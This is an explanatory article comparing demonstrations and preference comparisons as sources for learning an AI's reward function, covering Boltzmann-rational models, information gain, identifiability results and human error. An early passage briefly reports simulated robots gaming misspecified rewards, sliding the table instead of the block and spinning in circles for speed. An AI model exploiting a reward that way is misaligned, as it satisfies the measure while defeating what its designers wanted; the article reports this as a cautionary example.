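# Demonstrations and preference feedback as ways to specify an AI's objective, and which to gather first

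## What are demonstrations and preference feedback, and how does each specify an objective?

A machine learning system that acts, whether it moves a robot arm, plays a game or answers questions, needs an objective, which is a standard for judging one course of action better than another. Engineers often cannot write that standard as a formula, and then they have to get it from people. A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour that a person produces, such as a robot motion steered with a joystick or an answer written out in full. Preference feedback is a person's judgement of behaviour that already exists, usually made by comparing two or more behaviours and picking the best. Many projects collect both, and the usual advice is to collect demonstrations first.

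*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) simulates a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table, past a person and an open laptop. Four things matter: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. The scene also contains an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker pen, which don't matter. Roboticists have used such tasks for some time; *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) has one task for the table, one for the laptop and one for the upright cup. Most people would roughly agree on what a good motion looks like, but nobody can write down how many centimetres of clearance from the laptop are worth one centimetre from the person.

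An engineer could guess the numbers and adjust them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes how, on a similar arm task, the engineer tends to put more weight on efficiency until the motion looks smooth in one room, but then the arm passes too close to the person in another room. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) recounts the results of two cruder mistakes. A simulated robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the table instead, and a simulated car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles. But a person who cannot state the trade-off between laptop and bystander can still steer the arm themselves, or watch two motions and say which is better.

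### Trajectories, policies and rewards

A trajectory, written ξ, is one complete run of behaviour: the sequence of situations and actions from the moment the arm picks up the cup to the moment it sets the cup down. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its next action in each situation. A reward function R gives every trajectory a score, and a higher score means more of what the person wants. Robotics papers on this subject mostly assume that the score is linear:

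R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) is a list of the trajectory's features, numbers such as its distance from the laptop, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, take the features as given, so w is the only unknown. They also cap the length of w at 1. This restriction loses little, since doubling every weight doesn't change the ranking of trajectories.

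As a made-up example, suppose only two features count: average distance from the person and average distance from the laptop, in metres. Path A averages 0.6 from the person and 0.2 from the laptop, while path B averages 0.3 and 0.5. With a weight of 0.8 on the person and 0.6 on the laptop, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.54. With the weights swapped, A scores 0.52 and B scores 0.58. Both sets of weights describe someone who cares about the person and the laptop, but A scores higher under the first set and B under the second.

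The linear form is fairly flexible because a feature can be any function of the trajectory. For example, whether the cup passes three or four metres from the laptop doesn't matter, so Jeon and colleagues use distance features that level off. The serious restriction is the list of features. If Φ has no feature for how upright the cup is, no setting of w can express a preference for keeping it upright to avoid spilling the coffee.

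### From behaviour to weights

To work back from what a person does to the weights behind it, the learner needs a model of how the one depends on the other. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which people pick an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Better options are likelier, and none is certain. For a demonstration ξ_D the model gives

P(ξ_D | w) = exp(β R(ξ_D)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ)), summing over every possible trajectory ξ

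and for a comparison in which the person picks ξ₁ over ξ₂ it gives

P(ξ₁ | w) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))]

(This two-option version also goes by the name of the Bradley-Terry model. If the person sees more than two options, the denominator gains a term for each.)

The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they become nearly certain to choose the best option. In the example, someone who gives the person a weight of 0.8 and the laptop a weight of 0.6 picks path A over path B 65% of the time if β is 10, and 95% of the time if β is 50. Palan and colleagues give demonstrations and comparisons separate coefficients, which makes sense because a person may steer a robot arm badly and still judge its motions well.

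Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by supposing that a person settles for good enough and, on average, falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann pattern is the one with maximum entropy, meaning it makes no further assumptions, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the Boltzmann pattern when a modeller knows nothing else about the person, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way. If they err more systematically, a modeller who uses it will misinterpret their choices.

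The learner then uses the likelihood to apply Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible set of weights before seeing the data. It multiplies each probability by the likelihood of what the person did, then rescales the results to get the posterior. Suppose β is 10 and the learner starts with even odds on the two sets of weights above. If the person picks A over B, the learner gives 65% probability to the weights that favour the person. If the person makes the same choice again, and the two answers are independent, that probability rises to 77%.

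### Feedback as a choice from a set

The two formulas have the same numerator and differ only in what the denominator adds up. Jeon and colleagues built their paper on that observation. In their view, every piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options. A comparison shows the person both options explicitly, whereas the options in a demonstration are implicit and consist of every motion the person could have produced. Someone who steers the cup in a wide arc around the bystander has, in effect, turned down all the tighter arcs. The same reading covers less obvious behaviour, such as hitting the off switch. The person has chosen "stop here" over "let it carry on", and a learner can treat that choice as evidence about w too.

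Adding a third path to the example shows how the set of options affects what a choice reveals. Path C keeps 0.7 metres from the person and only 0.05 from the laptop. Suppose for simplicity that the person never errs. If they pick A over B, distance from the person must have at least as much weight as distance from the laptop, but it could have ten times as much. If instead they *demonstrate* A when they could have steered B or C, then A must also be at least as good as C, which means the weight on the person is at most one and a half times the weight on the laptop. The demonstration bounds the ratio on both sides, while the comparison bounds it on only one, because the demonstration had two alternatives to A instead of one. On a real arm, there would be thousands of alternatives.

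All of this depends on the learner having the right set of alternatives. Jeon and colleagues warn that nobody observes an implicit set, so the learner may assume the wrong one and draw the wrong conclusion. For example, if the joystick is too clumsy for anyone to steer path C, the absence of C reflects the joystick's limits rather than the person's preferences. Researchers also disagree somewhat over what belongs in the set. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a demonstration as feedback on the entire space of trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) counts only trajectories with the same starting point as alternatives to a demonstration, whereas a comparison can involve any two trajectories, even if they start in different places.

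A sum over every possible motion of an arm is impractical to compute, so each method needs an approximation. Merker and colleagues computed 50,000 motions in advance, and their simulated person draws both the demonstrations and the pairs for comparison from the same 60% of them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that the full sum is hard to handle when the space is large and the reward is not linear. Their algorithm treats a demonstration as better than anything the system has produced so far, which makes it much more like a batch of comparisons.

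The two channels also differ in who chooses the content, and the advice about which to gather first depends on this difference. The person decides what a demonstration contains and the learner only receives it, so Bıyık and colleagues call demonstrations a passive source. Comparisons can be an active source because the learner can choose what to ask about. If it is unsure about the laptop, for example, it can generate two motions that differ mainly in their distance from the laptop and ask the person to compare them.

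### Copying behaviour, or inferring the reward behind it

So far the learner has used demonstrations to infer weights. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it searches for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. A learner can also skip the reward function and use imitation learning, which trains the policy directly to reproduce the demonstrated action in each situation.

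The distinction matters when someone moves the laptop. An imitator has learned an arc around the old spot and may or may not adapt it sensibly, while a learner with the right weights can plan a new path around the new one. But inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of the person, a suitable list of features and a planner, and an error in any of them causes errors in the weights.

A learner can use comparisons in the same two ways. It can fit a reward function to them and then train a policy to score well on it, or it can adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. It cannot copy the winner of a comparison without asking how good the options were, because the better of two motions may still be a bad one that spills the coffee.

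### The same steps in a language model

For a language model, the trajectory is a written answer, and each action is the next token, a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but predicting text is a different task from following instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample requests and the model trains to reproduce them. This is imitation in the sense above, because no one infers a reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare several of the model's own answers to a request, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for departing too far from a fixed reference model. Direct preference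 optimization (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop, according to the survey of methods in *Large Language Models* (2026).

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, and trained first on written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then on rankings of model outputs for 33,000. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this sequence as the standard one, but adds that companies in practice repeat the process, collecting new comparisons as the model changes. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers now often leave out preference training where a program can check the answer. Demonstrations are also human feedback,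 but "RLHF" has come to mean learning from pairwise preferences, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, and it has that meaning here.

### The claim that demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues give the clearest version of the advice to start with demonstrations and then move on to preferences. Demonstrations, they argue, convey a high-level picture of what the person wants, but they are noisy and may miss some aspects of the reward. Preferences are fine-grained, and the learner can choose comparisons that target whatever remains ambiguous. In the cup example, one steered motion shows where the cup should go, roughly how high to carry it and that the robot should give the bystander some room. It also includes every wobble of the joystick, and if the person was watching the bystander, it may be a poor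 guide to how the robot should treat the laptop. A few well-chosen comparisons can then settle that question. The paper backs this intuition with a proof that, under its assumptions, starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

The idea goes back to Palan and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the later paper. They saw problems with both channels. Inverse reinforcement learning needs good demonstrations, which are scarce when a robot arm has more joints than the joystick has directions. Learning from comparisons alone is slow, because each answer only chooses between two options, while the reward function is a point in a continuous space. They described preference queries as "comparatively more accurate but less informative than demonstrations". Their method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to build a prior over w and comparisons to refine it. They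 cite earlier work by Ibarz and colleagues that combined the two on Atari games. By 2025, Brown and colleagues called demonstrations followed by preferences "the current standard approach".

Palan and colleagues also used the demonstration for a purpose that has little to do with priors. Their algorithm sometimes generated pairs in which neither motion came close to doing the task. A Stanford AI Lab post about the work shows one such pair and explains that people can hardly choose between the two in a way that reflects what they want, so their answers may mislead the learner. Palan and colleagues therefore had the person rank the demonstration alongside two new motions. If one of the new motions ranked first, it replaced the demonstration in the next round. Every question then included at least one tolerable way to do the task. This is a second reason to have a demonstration before the comparisons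 start, and the proof about information does not cover it.

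## How much can each channel reveal about the objective?

Bits give the two channels a common scale. If a learner has narrowed the person's objective to eight equally likely reward functions, it is three bits short of certainty, because three yes-or-no answers that each halve the list would leave only one. The information gain of a demonstration or a comparison is the number of bits the learner expects it to remove:

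information gain = H(response) − H(response | R)

H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about what the person will do. The second measures how unsure it would still be if it knew the true reward function R, which is due to human error. Only the difference between the two terms is useful for learning R. If a person can't tell two motions apart, the learner can't predict the answer and, as Bıyık and colleagues point out, gains nothing from it.

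A two-way comparison has two possible responses, so it gives at most one bit of information about the objective. A demonstration has as many possible outcomes as there are motions the person could make, so its maximum is much higher. Human error keeps both channels below their maximums.

### Bits per item and bits per minute

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the eight reward functions has its own best trajectory. A demonstrator produces the right trajectory 65% of the time and each of the seven wrong ones 5% of the time. Before the demonstration, the learner considers all eight reward functions equally likely, so the first term is 3 bits. The second term is 1.92 bits, so the learner gains 1.08 bits. The demonstrator's errors remove almost two thirds of the 3 bits that a perfect demonstrator could have conveyed.

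Comparing two motions is easier, so we assume the person answers correctly 95% of the time. If four of the eight reward functions rank the first motion higher and four rank the second higher, the answer provides 0.71 bits. If only one of the eight ranks the first motion higher, the person already has an 84% chance of choosing the second, and the gain falls to 0.35 bits. If all eight rank the same motion higher, the gain is zero however carefully the person answers.

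Now suppose a demonstration takes three minutes and a comparison takes thirty seconds.

| Item of feedback | Bits per item | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, right 65% of the time | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Comparison that splits the eight in half | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Comparison that singles out one of the eight | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The demonstration gives more information per item than a comparison, but less per minute than even the badly aimed one. It would have to take less than about 46 seconds to give more per minute than the well-aimed one. In the three minutes that one demonstration takes, the person could answer six comparisons. If there are three different ways to split the candidate objectives in half, and the learner asks about each split twice, the six answers give 2.64 of the 3 bits.

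In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) describe the time people spend labelling comparisons as a major bottleneck, and they reduce it by batching. Their interface shows a map of the situations a simulated robot can be in, and the person labels whole regions at once instead of judging one pair after another. On some simple tasks, this produced much better agents for the same amount of human time.

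However, which channel gives more information per minute depends on how much the learner has left to find out. Suppose there are 1,024 possible reward functions instead of eight, and the demonstrator is still right 65% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other 1,023 trajectories. One demonstration now gives 5.6 bits, or 1.9 per minute. The best comparison still gives 0.71 bits, because it has only two possible answers. With these timings, demonstrations give more information per minute until the learner has narrowed the list to about 260 reward functions. After that, comparisons give more, as long as the learner can find pairs that split the list well.

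Reliability also affects which channel is more informative. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that comparisons reveal more than demonstrations when the rationality coefficient is low, and demonstrations reveal more when it is high, even when both channels have the same coefficient. The eight-way example shows how this can happen. Suppose that in both channels the person is thirteen times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. Then the demonstrator is right 65% of the time, for a gain of 1.08 bits, and the person comparing two motions is right 93% of the time, for a gain of 0.63 bits. If the odds drop to three to one, the demonstrator, who has seven wrong options, is right only 30% of the time, while the person comparing two motions, who has one, is still right 75% of the time. The gains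 are then 0.15 bits for the demonstration and 0.19 for the comparison.

### What a demonstration leaves open

In the eight-way example, each reward function had a different best trajectory. In practice, many reward functions share the same best trajectory, and even a perfect demonstrator can't help the learner tell those functions apart.

Take the robot arm with the cup again, and suppose it has only three possible paths. Path *a* stays clear of both the person and the laptop, path *b* stays clear of only the person, and path *c* stays clear of only the laptop. With one feature for each kind of clearance,

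Φ(a) = (1, 1), Φ(b) = (1, 0), Φ(c) = (0, 1)

Let the true weights be w = (2, 1), so that clearance from the person counts double. The scores are 3 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 1 for *c*. Suppose also that the person never errs. They demonstrate *a*, and the learner concludes that *a* is at least as good as each alternative:

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) = w₂ ≥ 0

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(c)) = w₁ ≥ 0

Both weights are therefore positive or zero. If we picture w as an arrow that could point in any direction on a sheet of paper, a quarter of those directions remain possible. They make up the feasible reward region, the set of reward functions consistent with all the feedback so far. More demonstrations don't shrink this region, because the person will demonstrate *a* every time.

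If the person also picks *b* over *c*, the learner can add w₁ ≥ w₂, and only an eighth of the directions remain. While path *a* is open, this doesn't change the learner's choice, since every reward function in the larger region also puts *a* first. But if a box on the table blocks *a*, the demonstration alone gives the learner no grounds for choosing between brushing past the laptop and brushing past the person. With the comparison, the learner takes path *b*.

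Comparisons can be wasted too. The comparisons *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* reach the eighth without a demonstration, but *a* over *b* and *a* over *c* leave the same quarter as the demonstration does. Jeon and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot crosses a room with a rug. Both paths in their comparison reach the goal, so the answer rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug but gives no information about the goal. One demonstration gives information about both.

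### What errors can add

Even the full ranking of the three paths doesn't determine the weights. With w = (3, 1) the scores are 4, 3 and 1, which puts the paths in the same order as w = (2, 1). A person who never errs gives identical answers under both sets of weights, no matter how many comparisons of these paths the learner requests. Yet clearance from the person counts three times as much as clearance from the laptop under the first set and only twice as much under the second.

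If a person errs in the Boltzmann-rational way, a learner can tell w = (2, 1) from w = (3, 1) by how often the person errs. With β = 1, the person chooses *b* over *c* 73% of the time under the first and 88% under the second, because a larger gap in reward makes a mistake less likely. The learner can find the ratio of the weights without knowing β. The log-odds of *b* against *c* are β(w₁ − w₂), and those of *a* against *b* are βw₂, so dividing the first by the second cancels β and gives w₁/w₂ − 1.

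Noisy demonstrations carry the same information. Someone with w = (2, 1) who demonstrates many times will produce *b* about 2.7 times as often as *c*, and someone with w = (3, 1) about 7.4 times as often. A demonstrator who makes mistakes often enough therefore reveals a preference for *b* over *c*, which a perfect demonstrator never does.

To tell a choice frequency of 73% from one of 88% with an error rate of about 3%, a learner needs around a hundred independent answers to the same question, and a person who is asked the same question a hundred times will probably just repeat their first answer. Inferring the size of a preference from these frequencies also depends on the Boltzmann-rational model being right about how people's error rates fall as the gap in value between the options grows. In practice, it is safer to rely on the ranking than on the frequencies.

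### From five queries to unlimited queries

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues measure how the feasible reward region shrinks. They assume that the reward is linear in known features and that the feedback comes from an expert who never makes mistakes. Their main illustration is a small gridworld with two features, where an agent moves one square at a time. They compare four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and emergency stops.

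With five randomly drawn queries of each kind, demonstrations leave the smallest region. Each one shows which action is better than the alternatives in every square the agent visits, so it adds many constraints, while a comparison adds one. With unlimited queries, comparisons leave the smallest region instead.

The paper's Proposition 1 proves the second result. Every constraint from a demonstration ranks an optimal trajectory above another trajectory with the same starting point. Unlimited comparisons include all of those pairs, so any weights consistent with the comparisons are also consistent with the demonstrations. The comparisons also include pairs in which neither trajectory is optimal, like *b* and *c* above, which demonstrations by a perfect expert never rank. For the region to be strictly smaller, at least one of these extra rankings must not follow from the demonstrations. The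 paper's appendix states this as an assumption, which seems mild.

It is less clear how many comparisons it takes to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues repeated the measurement with budgets of 1 to 20 queries, averaging over 100 random draws at each. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, although comparisons came close from about 15 queries onwards. The paper nevertheless describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations. The proof predicts this, but the experiment didn't show it. The queries were random, so a learner that chose its comparisons well would presumably catch up sooner.

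Choosing trajectories at random made comparisons much less informative in the paper's second environment, where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The true reward has a weight of −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. Two random trajectories rarely differ in whether they touch lava, so many comparisons gave no information about the most important weight. Emergency stops did better than comparisons here, even though they left the largest region in the gridworld, because an expert tends to hit the button just before the agent enters the lava.

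Larian and colleagues then replaced random choice with an algorithm that picks first the layouts and then the queries that add the most new constraints. They tested the learned reward on layouts the algorithm hadn't used and measured regret, which is how far the resulting behaviour falls short of the best possible under the true reward. Regret fell to zero for all four kinds of feedback in the gridworld, and nearly to zero in the lava environment. Demonstrations still needed fewer layouts than comparisons, an average of 4.9 against 6.9 across the two environments. So the choice of questions mattered more than the choice of channel. But the algorithm uses the true weights to choose, as a teacher who knew them could, and a learner still trying to find them can't choose as well.

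### What one environment cannot reveal

The algorithm picks layouts as well as queries because the paper also shows that feedback can't reveal the weight on a feature that is the same for every available path. For example, if the laptop sits in a far corner of the table and every path the arm can take stays the same distance from it, the weight on that distance cancels out of every comparison and every demonstration. No amount of feedback in that layout can show whether the laptop matters.

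Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. Suppose a second environment allows two trajectories whose features differ in a direction that no combination of the feature differences possible in the first environment can produce. Then at least one wrong reward function fits all the feedback the first environment could ever supply but conflicts with feedback from the second. In the cup example, moving the laptop solves the problem. In the paper's sample of 200 layouts of a two-by-three grid, demonstrations narrowed the feasible weights to a thin wedge in some layouts and left a large part of the space feasible in others.

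A demonstration in a new environment can also give the same information as a comparison. If path *a* is blocked, a person who demonstrates the best remaining path will take *b*, and the learner finds out that *b* is better than *c*. Perfect demonstrations reveal only what is best in the situations where they take place, so varying the situations makes them reveal more.

### The exact ambiguity of each source

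The most complete account of what unlimited data can reveal is *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). It allows the reward to take any value for each step (a situation, an action and the resulting situation), rather than assuming a linear reward. For each source of data, the paper identifies which changes to the reward function would leave the data exactly the same, so that a learner could never detect them from that source.

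Two kinds of change come up repeatedly. The first is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. It assigns each situation an arbitrary bonus, which the agent gains on arriving and loses on leaving. With a discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less, these amounts need a small adjustment. If holding the cup above the shelf carries a bonus of 5, the arm gains 5 on the way in and loses 5 on the way out, so it has no new reason to go there. The rewards for individual steps are quite different, but the best behaviour is the same.

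The second kind moves reward between chance outcomes. Suppose that when the arm lets go of the cup, the cup stays upright half the time and tips over otherwise. A reward of 1 for either outcome has the same average as a reward of 2 for upright and 0 for tipped. Someone deciding whether to let go cares only about the average, so they act the same way under both rewards.

With these two changes in hand, the main results of Skalse and colleagues fit in a table.

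| Source, with unlimited data | What the learner still can't determine |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator | Everything except which actions are best in the situations the demonstrator visits |
| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, the split of reward between chance outcomes, and the reward of steps the agent can never reach |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same bonus for every starting situation, and the reward of steps the agent can never reach |
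| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments | Only the reward of steps that can't happen |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The overall scale, the reward of steps that can't happen and, in some environments, how far apart the rewards of different steps are |

(The first row simplifies slightly. Rewards outside the visited situations can vary a great deal, but they can't make it attractive for the demonstrator to go there.)

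Comparisons of fragments reveal the most because a fragment can end anywhere. One that ends with the cup above the shelf includes the bonus for arriving but not the penalty for leaving, so potential shaping shows up in the choices. Over a complete trajectory, the bonuses and penalties cancel except for the term at the start, so shaping is much harder to detect. A fragment in which the cup tips over can also be compared directly with one in which it stays upright.

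The table also confirms the odd result from the three paths that a person who errs can reveal more than one who doesn't. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the Boltzmann-rational model and on seeing every pair many times, and that many other kinds of error would not reveal how large the gaps are. They also warn that real demonstrators are rarely either optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The results are upper limits on what a learner could recover if its model of the person were correct, and they don't measure how fast it would learn.

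People often argue for using both channels because each can rule out objectives that the other leaves open. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. But they add that, within one environment, most sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity, and they see more promise in data from several environments. Unlimited Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments would make demonstrations redundant, so the case for demonstrations as a source of information depends on comparisons being limited, as they always are in practice.

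### When leftover ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. While path *a* is open, a learner that has narrowed w to a quarter of the possible directions behaves exactly as well as one that knows w. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that almost every data source they study, including demonstrations by a perfect demonstrator, is enough to find the best behaviour in the environment that supplied the data.

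The exception is error-free comparisons in an environment with chance outcomes. Suppose path *a* is temporarily blocked, and the arm can either take path *b* or wait. Waiting leads to path *a* half the time and path *c* the other half. With w = (3, 1), waiting is worth 2.5 on average and *b* is worth 3, so the arm should take *b*. With w = (3, 2), waiting is worth 3.5 on average and *b* is still worth 3, so the arm should wait. Both sets of weights rank the paths *a*, *b*, *c*, so a learner that has only the ranking can't decide. It also needs to know how far apart the paths are in value, which it could learn from choice frequencies or by asking the person to compare gambles.

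Harmless ambiguity can become harmful when the environment changes. If the cup in the earlier example is moved to a steadier table, where it stays upright 90% of the time, letting go is still worth 1 on average under the first reward but 1.8 under the second. No demonstration at the old table could have distinguished the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of the outcomes change, a reward function that fits the old demonstrations perfectly can give an action any average value. This holds for both perfect and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. This particular problem disappears if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and not on the outcome of the step. It also doesn't arise with Boltzmann-rational comparisons of fragments, unless the new environment allows steps that were impossible in the old one.

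Whether ambiguity about the reward function is a problem depends on the purpose of the learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that someone who only wants to copy a demonstrator's behaviour doesn't need the true reward function, as long as the inferred one helps with the copying. The ambiguity is an obstacle for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator actually cares about.

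In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that a pass-or-fail test for harmlessness is hard to apply and too coarse. A problem fails the test if even one reward function in the feasible set leads to slightly different behaviour, even when the resulting loss is almost zero. They propose measuring the loss instead. For each action the learner might take, their method finds the reward function in the feasible set under which the learner would lose the most, then chooses the action for which this worst loss is smallest. They call the loss that remains the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that use.

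In the three-path example, suppose w has length at most 1 and the learner has seen only the demonstration of *a*. If *a* is open, the learner takes it and the worst-case loss is zero. If the box blocks *a*, choosing *b* could lose as much as 1 if only the laptop matters, and choosing *c* could lose as much if only the person matters. A fair coin toss between them limits the expected loss to 0.5, the lowest limit possible. Comparing *b* with *c* brings the worst-case loss back to zero. The comparison therefore reduces the worst-case expected loss by 0.5 if *a* is blocked and by nothing if *a* stays open.

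### A check on neural reward models

Most of this theory assumes a handful of known features or a small, fully known environment. Larger systems usually represent the reward with a neural network, which has no short list of weights to narrow down. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, compares different kinds of feedback in that setting. The researchers simulate the feedback, so they know the true reward and can check the learned one against it.

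The researchers used ten environments: six simulated bodies that walk, run or swim, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. In each, they generated 10,000 segments of behaviour, up to 50 steps long, from agents at various stages of training. For comparisons, a simulated person preferred the segment with the higher true reward, and the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal rewards. For demonstrations, the best of several expert agents acted from a given starting situation. The researchers also tested four other kinds of feedback, including ratings. They trained a separate reward network on each kind, then trained new agents on the learned rewards. They did this for each of five separately generated datasets.

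On the six simulated bodies, the rewards learned from comparisons correlated highly with the true reward, and those learned from demonstrations correlated noticeably less. Agents trained on demonstrations often did no worse, though, contrary to what the theory might suggest. Of the six kinds of feedback, demonstrations produced the best agents on the swimming body. On a humanoid body, agents came close to expert performance although the learned rewards, especially the one from demonstrations, correlated poorly with the true one. On a four-legged body, the correlation was high, but the agents fell well short of the experts. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the agents performed.

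Harmless ambiguity would explain part of this. Potential shaping alone can change the reward of every step and ruin the correlation without changing the best behaviour. A reward network can therefore be wrong about most segments and still train a good agent, provided it ranks expert behaviour highest. When the correlation is high but the agent is mediocre, there must be some other cause, such as errors in the few places that the agent learns to exploit.

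The results seem to contradict Larian and colleagues in one respect. Comparisons held up relatively well when the researchers cut the number of items, so demonstrations had no clear advantage with little data. This is probably because the study treats each demonstration as a segment that beats a single segment of random behaviour, rather than as a choice from every possible trajectory. A demonstration then becomes a two-way comparison whose winner is predictable, and by the arithmetic of the eight reward functions, such a comparison carries little information. The advantage that Larian and colleagues measured comes from comparing each demonstration with many alternatives, so a learner that uses only one alternative loses most of it.

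The study also trained each agent in the same environment its feedback came from. No agent ever found path *a* blocked, which is the case in which the theory predicts that a reward learned from demonstrations will fail.

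## How do human mistakes and effort differ between the two channels?

The calculations so far assumed a known rate of human error and mostly treated the errors as random. More data averages out random errors because they scatter around what the person wants. But systematic errors lean the same way every time, so more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Suppose someone wants the cup to pass 50 centimetres from the laptop. The joystick throws each demonstration off by about 10 centimetres in either direction, and from where the person sits, the gap looks 8 centimetres wider than it is. The average demonstrated distance is 42 centimetres, give or take 5 after four demonstrations and give or take 1 after a hundred. The extra demonstrations nearly eliminate the joystick error but not the 8-centimetre error, so the correct answer of 50 looks much less plausible after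 a hundred demonstrations than after four. Comparisons made from the same chair have the same kind of error, because the gap looks too wide in both motions being compared.

### What goes wrong when people demonstrate

A demonstrator has to know what good behaviour is and also produce it, which is hard with a many-jointed robot arm. The resulting mistakes are often systematic rather than random. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off centre. A learner that assumed they were competent would probably place the pad too close to the middle, however many demonstrations it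 received.

People can also steer well and still demonstrate something they don't want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers in a simulated autonomous car. The students experienced four unlabelled driving styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the jitter so that the students wouldn't recognise their own driving from the quirks of the simulator.

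On average, the students preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, though they usually preferred the style they thought was theirs. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual driving. One student, riding with a copy of their own driving, remarked that the car left more room than they would have.

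The study is small, and the preference for caution depended on the situation. The difference was significant on only two of the four driving tasks, and on one of the others the students chose a slightly more aggressive style than their own. It also isn't clear that their own driving was a mistake. Passengers, unlike drivers, don't know what the car is about to do, so the students may have correctly shown how they like to drive rather than how they like to be driven. In either case, more demonstrations would give the learner a more accurate picture of how the person drives, which differs from how they want their car to drive.

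Risk distorts choices in a way that random error can't explain. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), ten people stacked cups with a robot arm and tried to earn as many points as possible. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The Boltzmann-rational model can't produce that figure if the reward is the number of points, because it gives the option with the lower average a probability of at most 50%, reached at β = 0.

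A small change to the model can reverse the choice it predicts. If people felt a reward of R points as R to the power 0.9, for example, the certain 20 points would feel like 14.8, and the one-in-five chance of 105 would be worth only 13.2. Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics that bends rewards in this way and also accounts for people misjudging probabilities. It predicted people's choices much better than the Boltzmann-rational model did. But a small distortion can easily reverse this choice because the two towers differ by only one point on average. In a related survey about stopping at a yellow light, people picked the better option 93% of the time when the averages were far apart.

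Bıyık and colleagues cite this result as a problem with demonstrations. But the people in the experiment were choosing between two known options, which resembles a comparison at least as much as a demonstration. The same caution should affect both channels whenever people choose before they know the outcome. It needn't affect a comparison of two finished clips, because people can already see whether the tower stood or fell.

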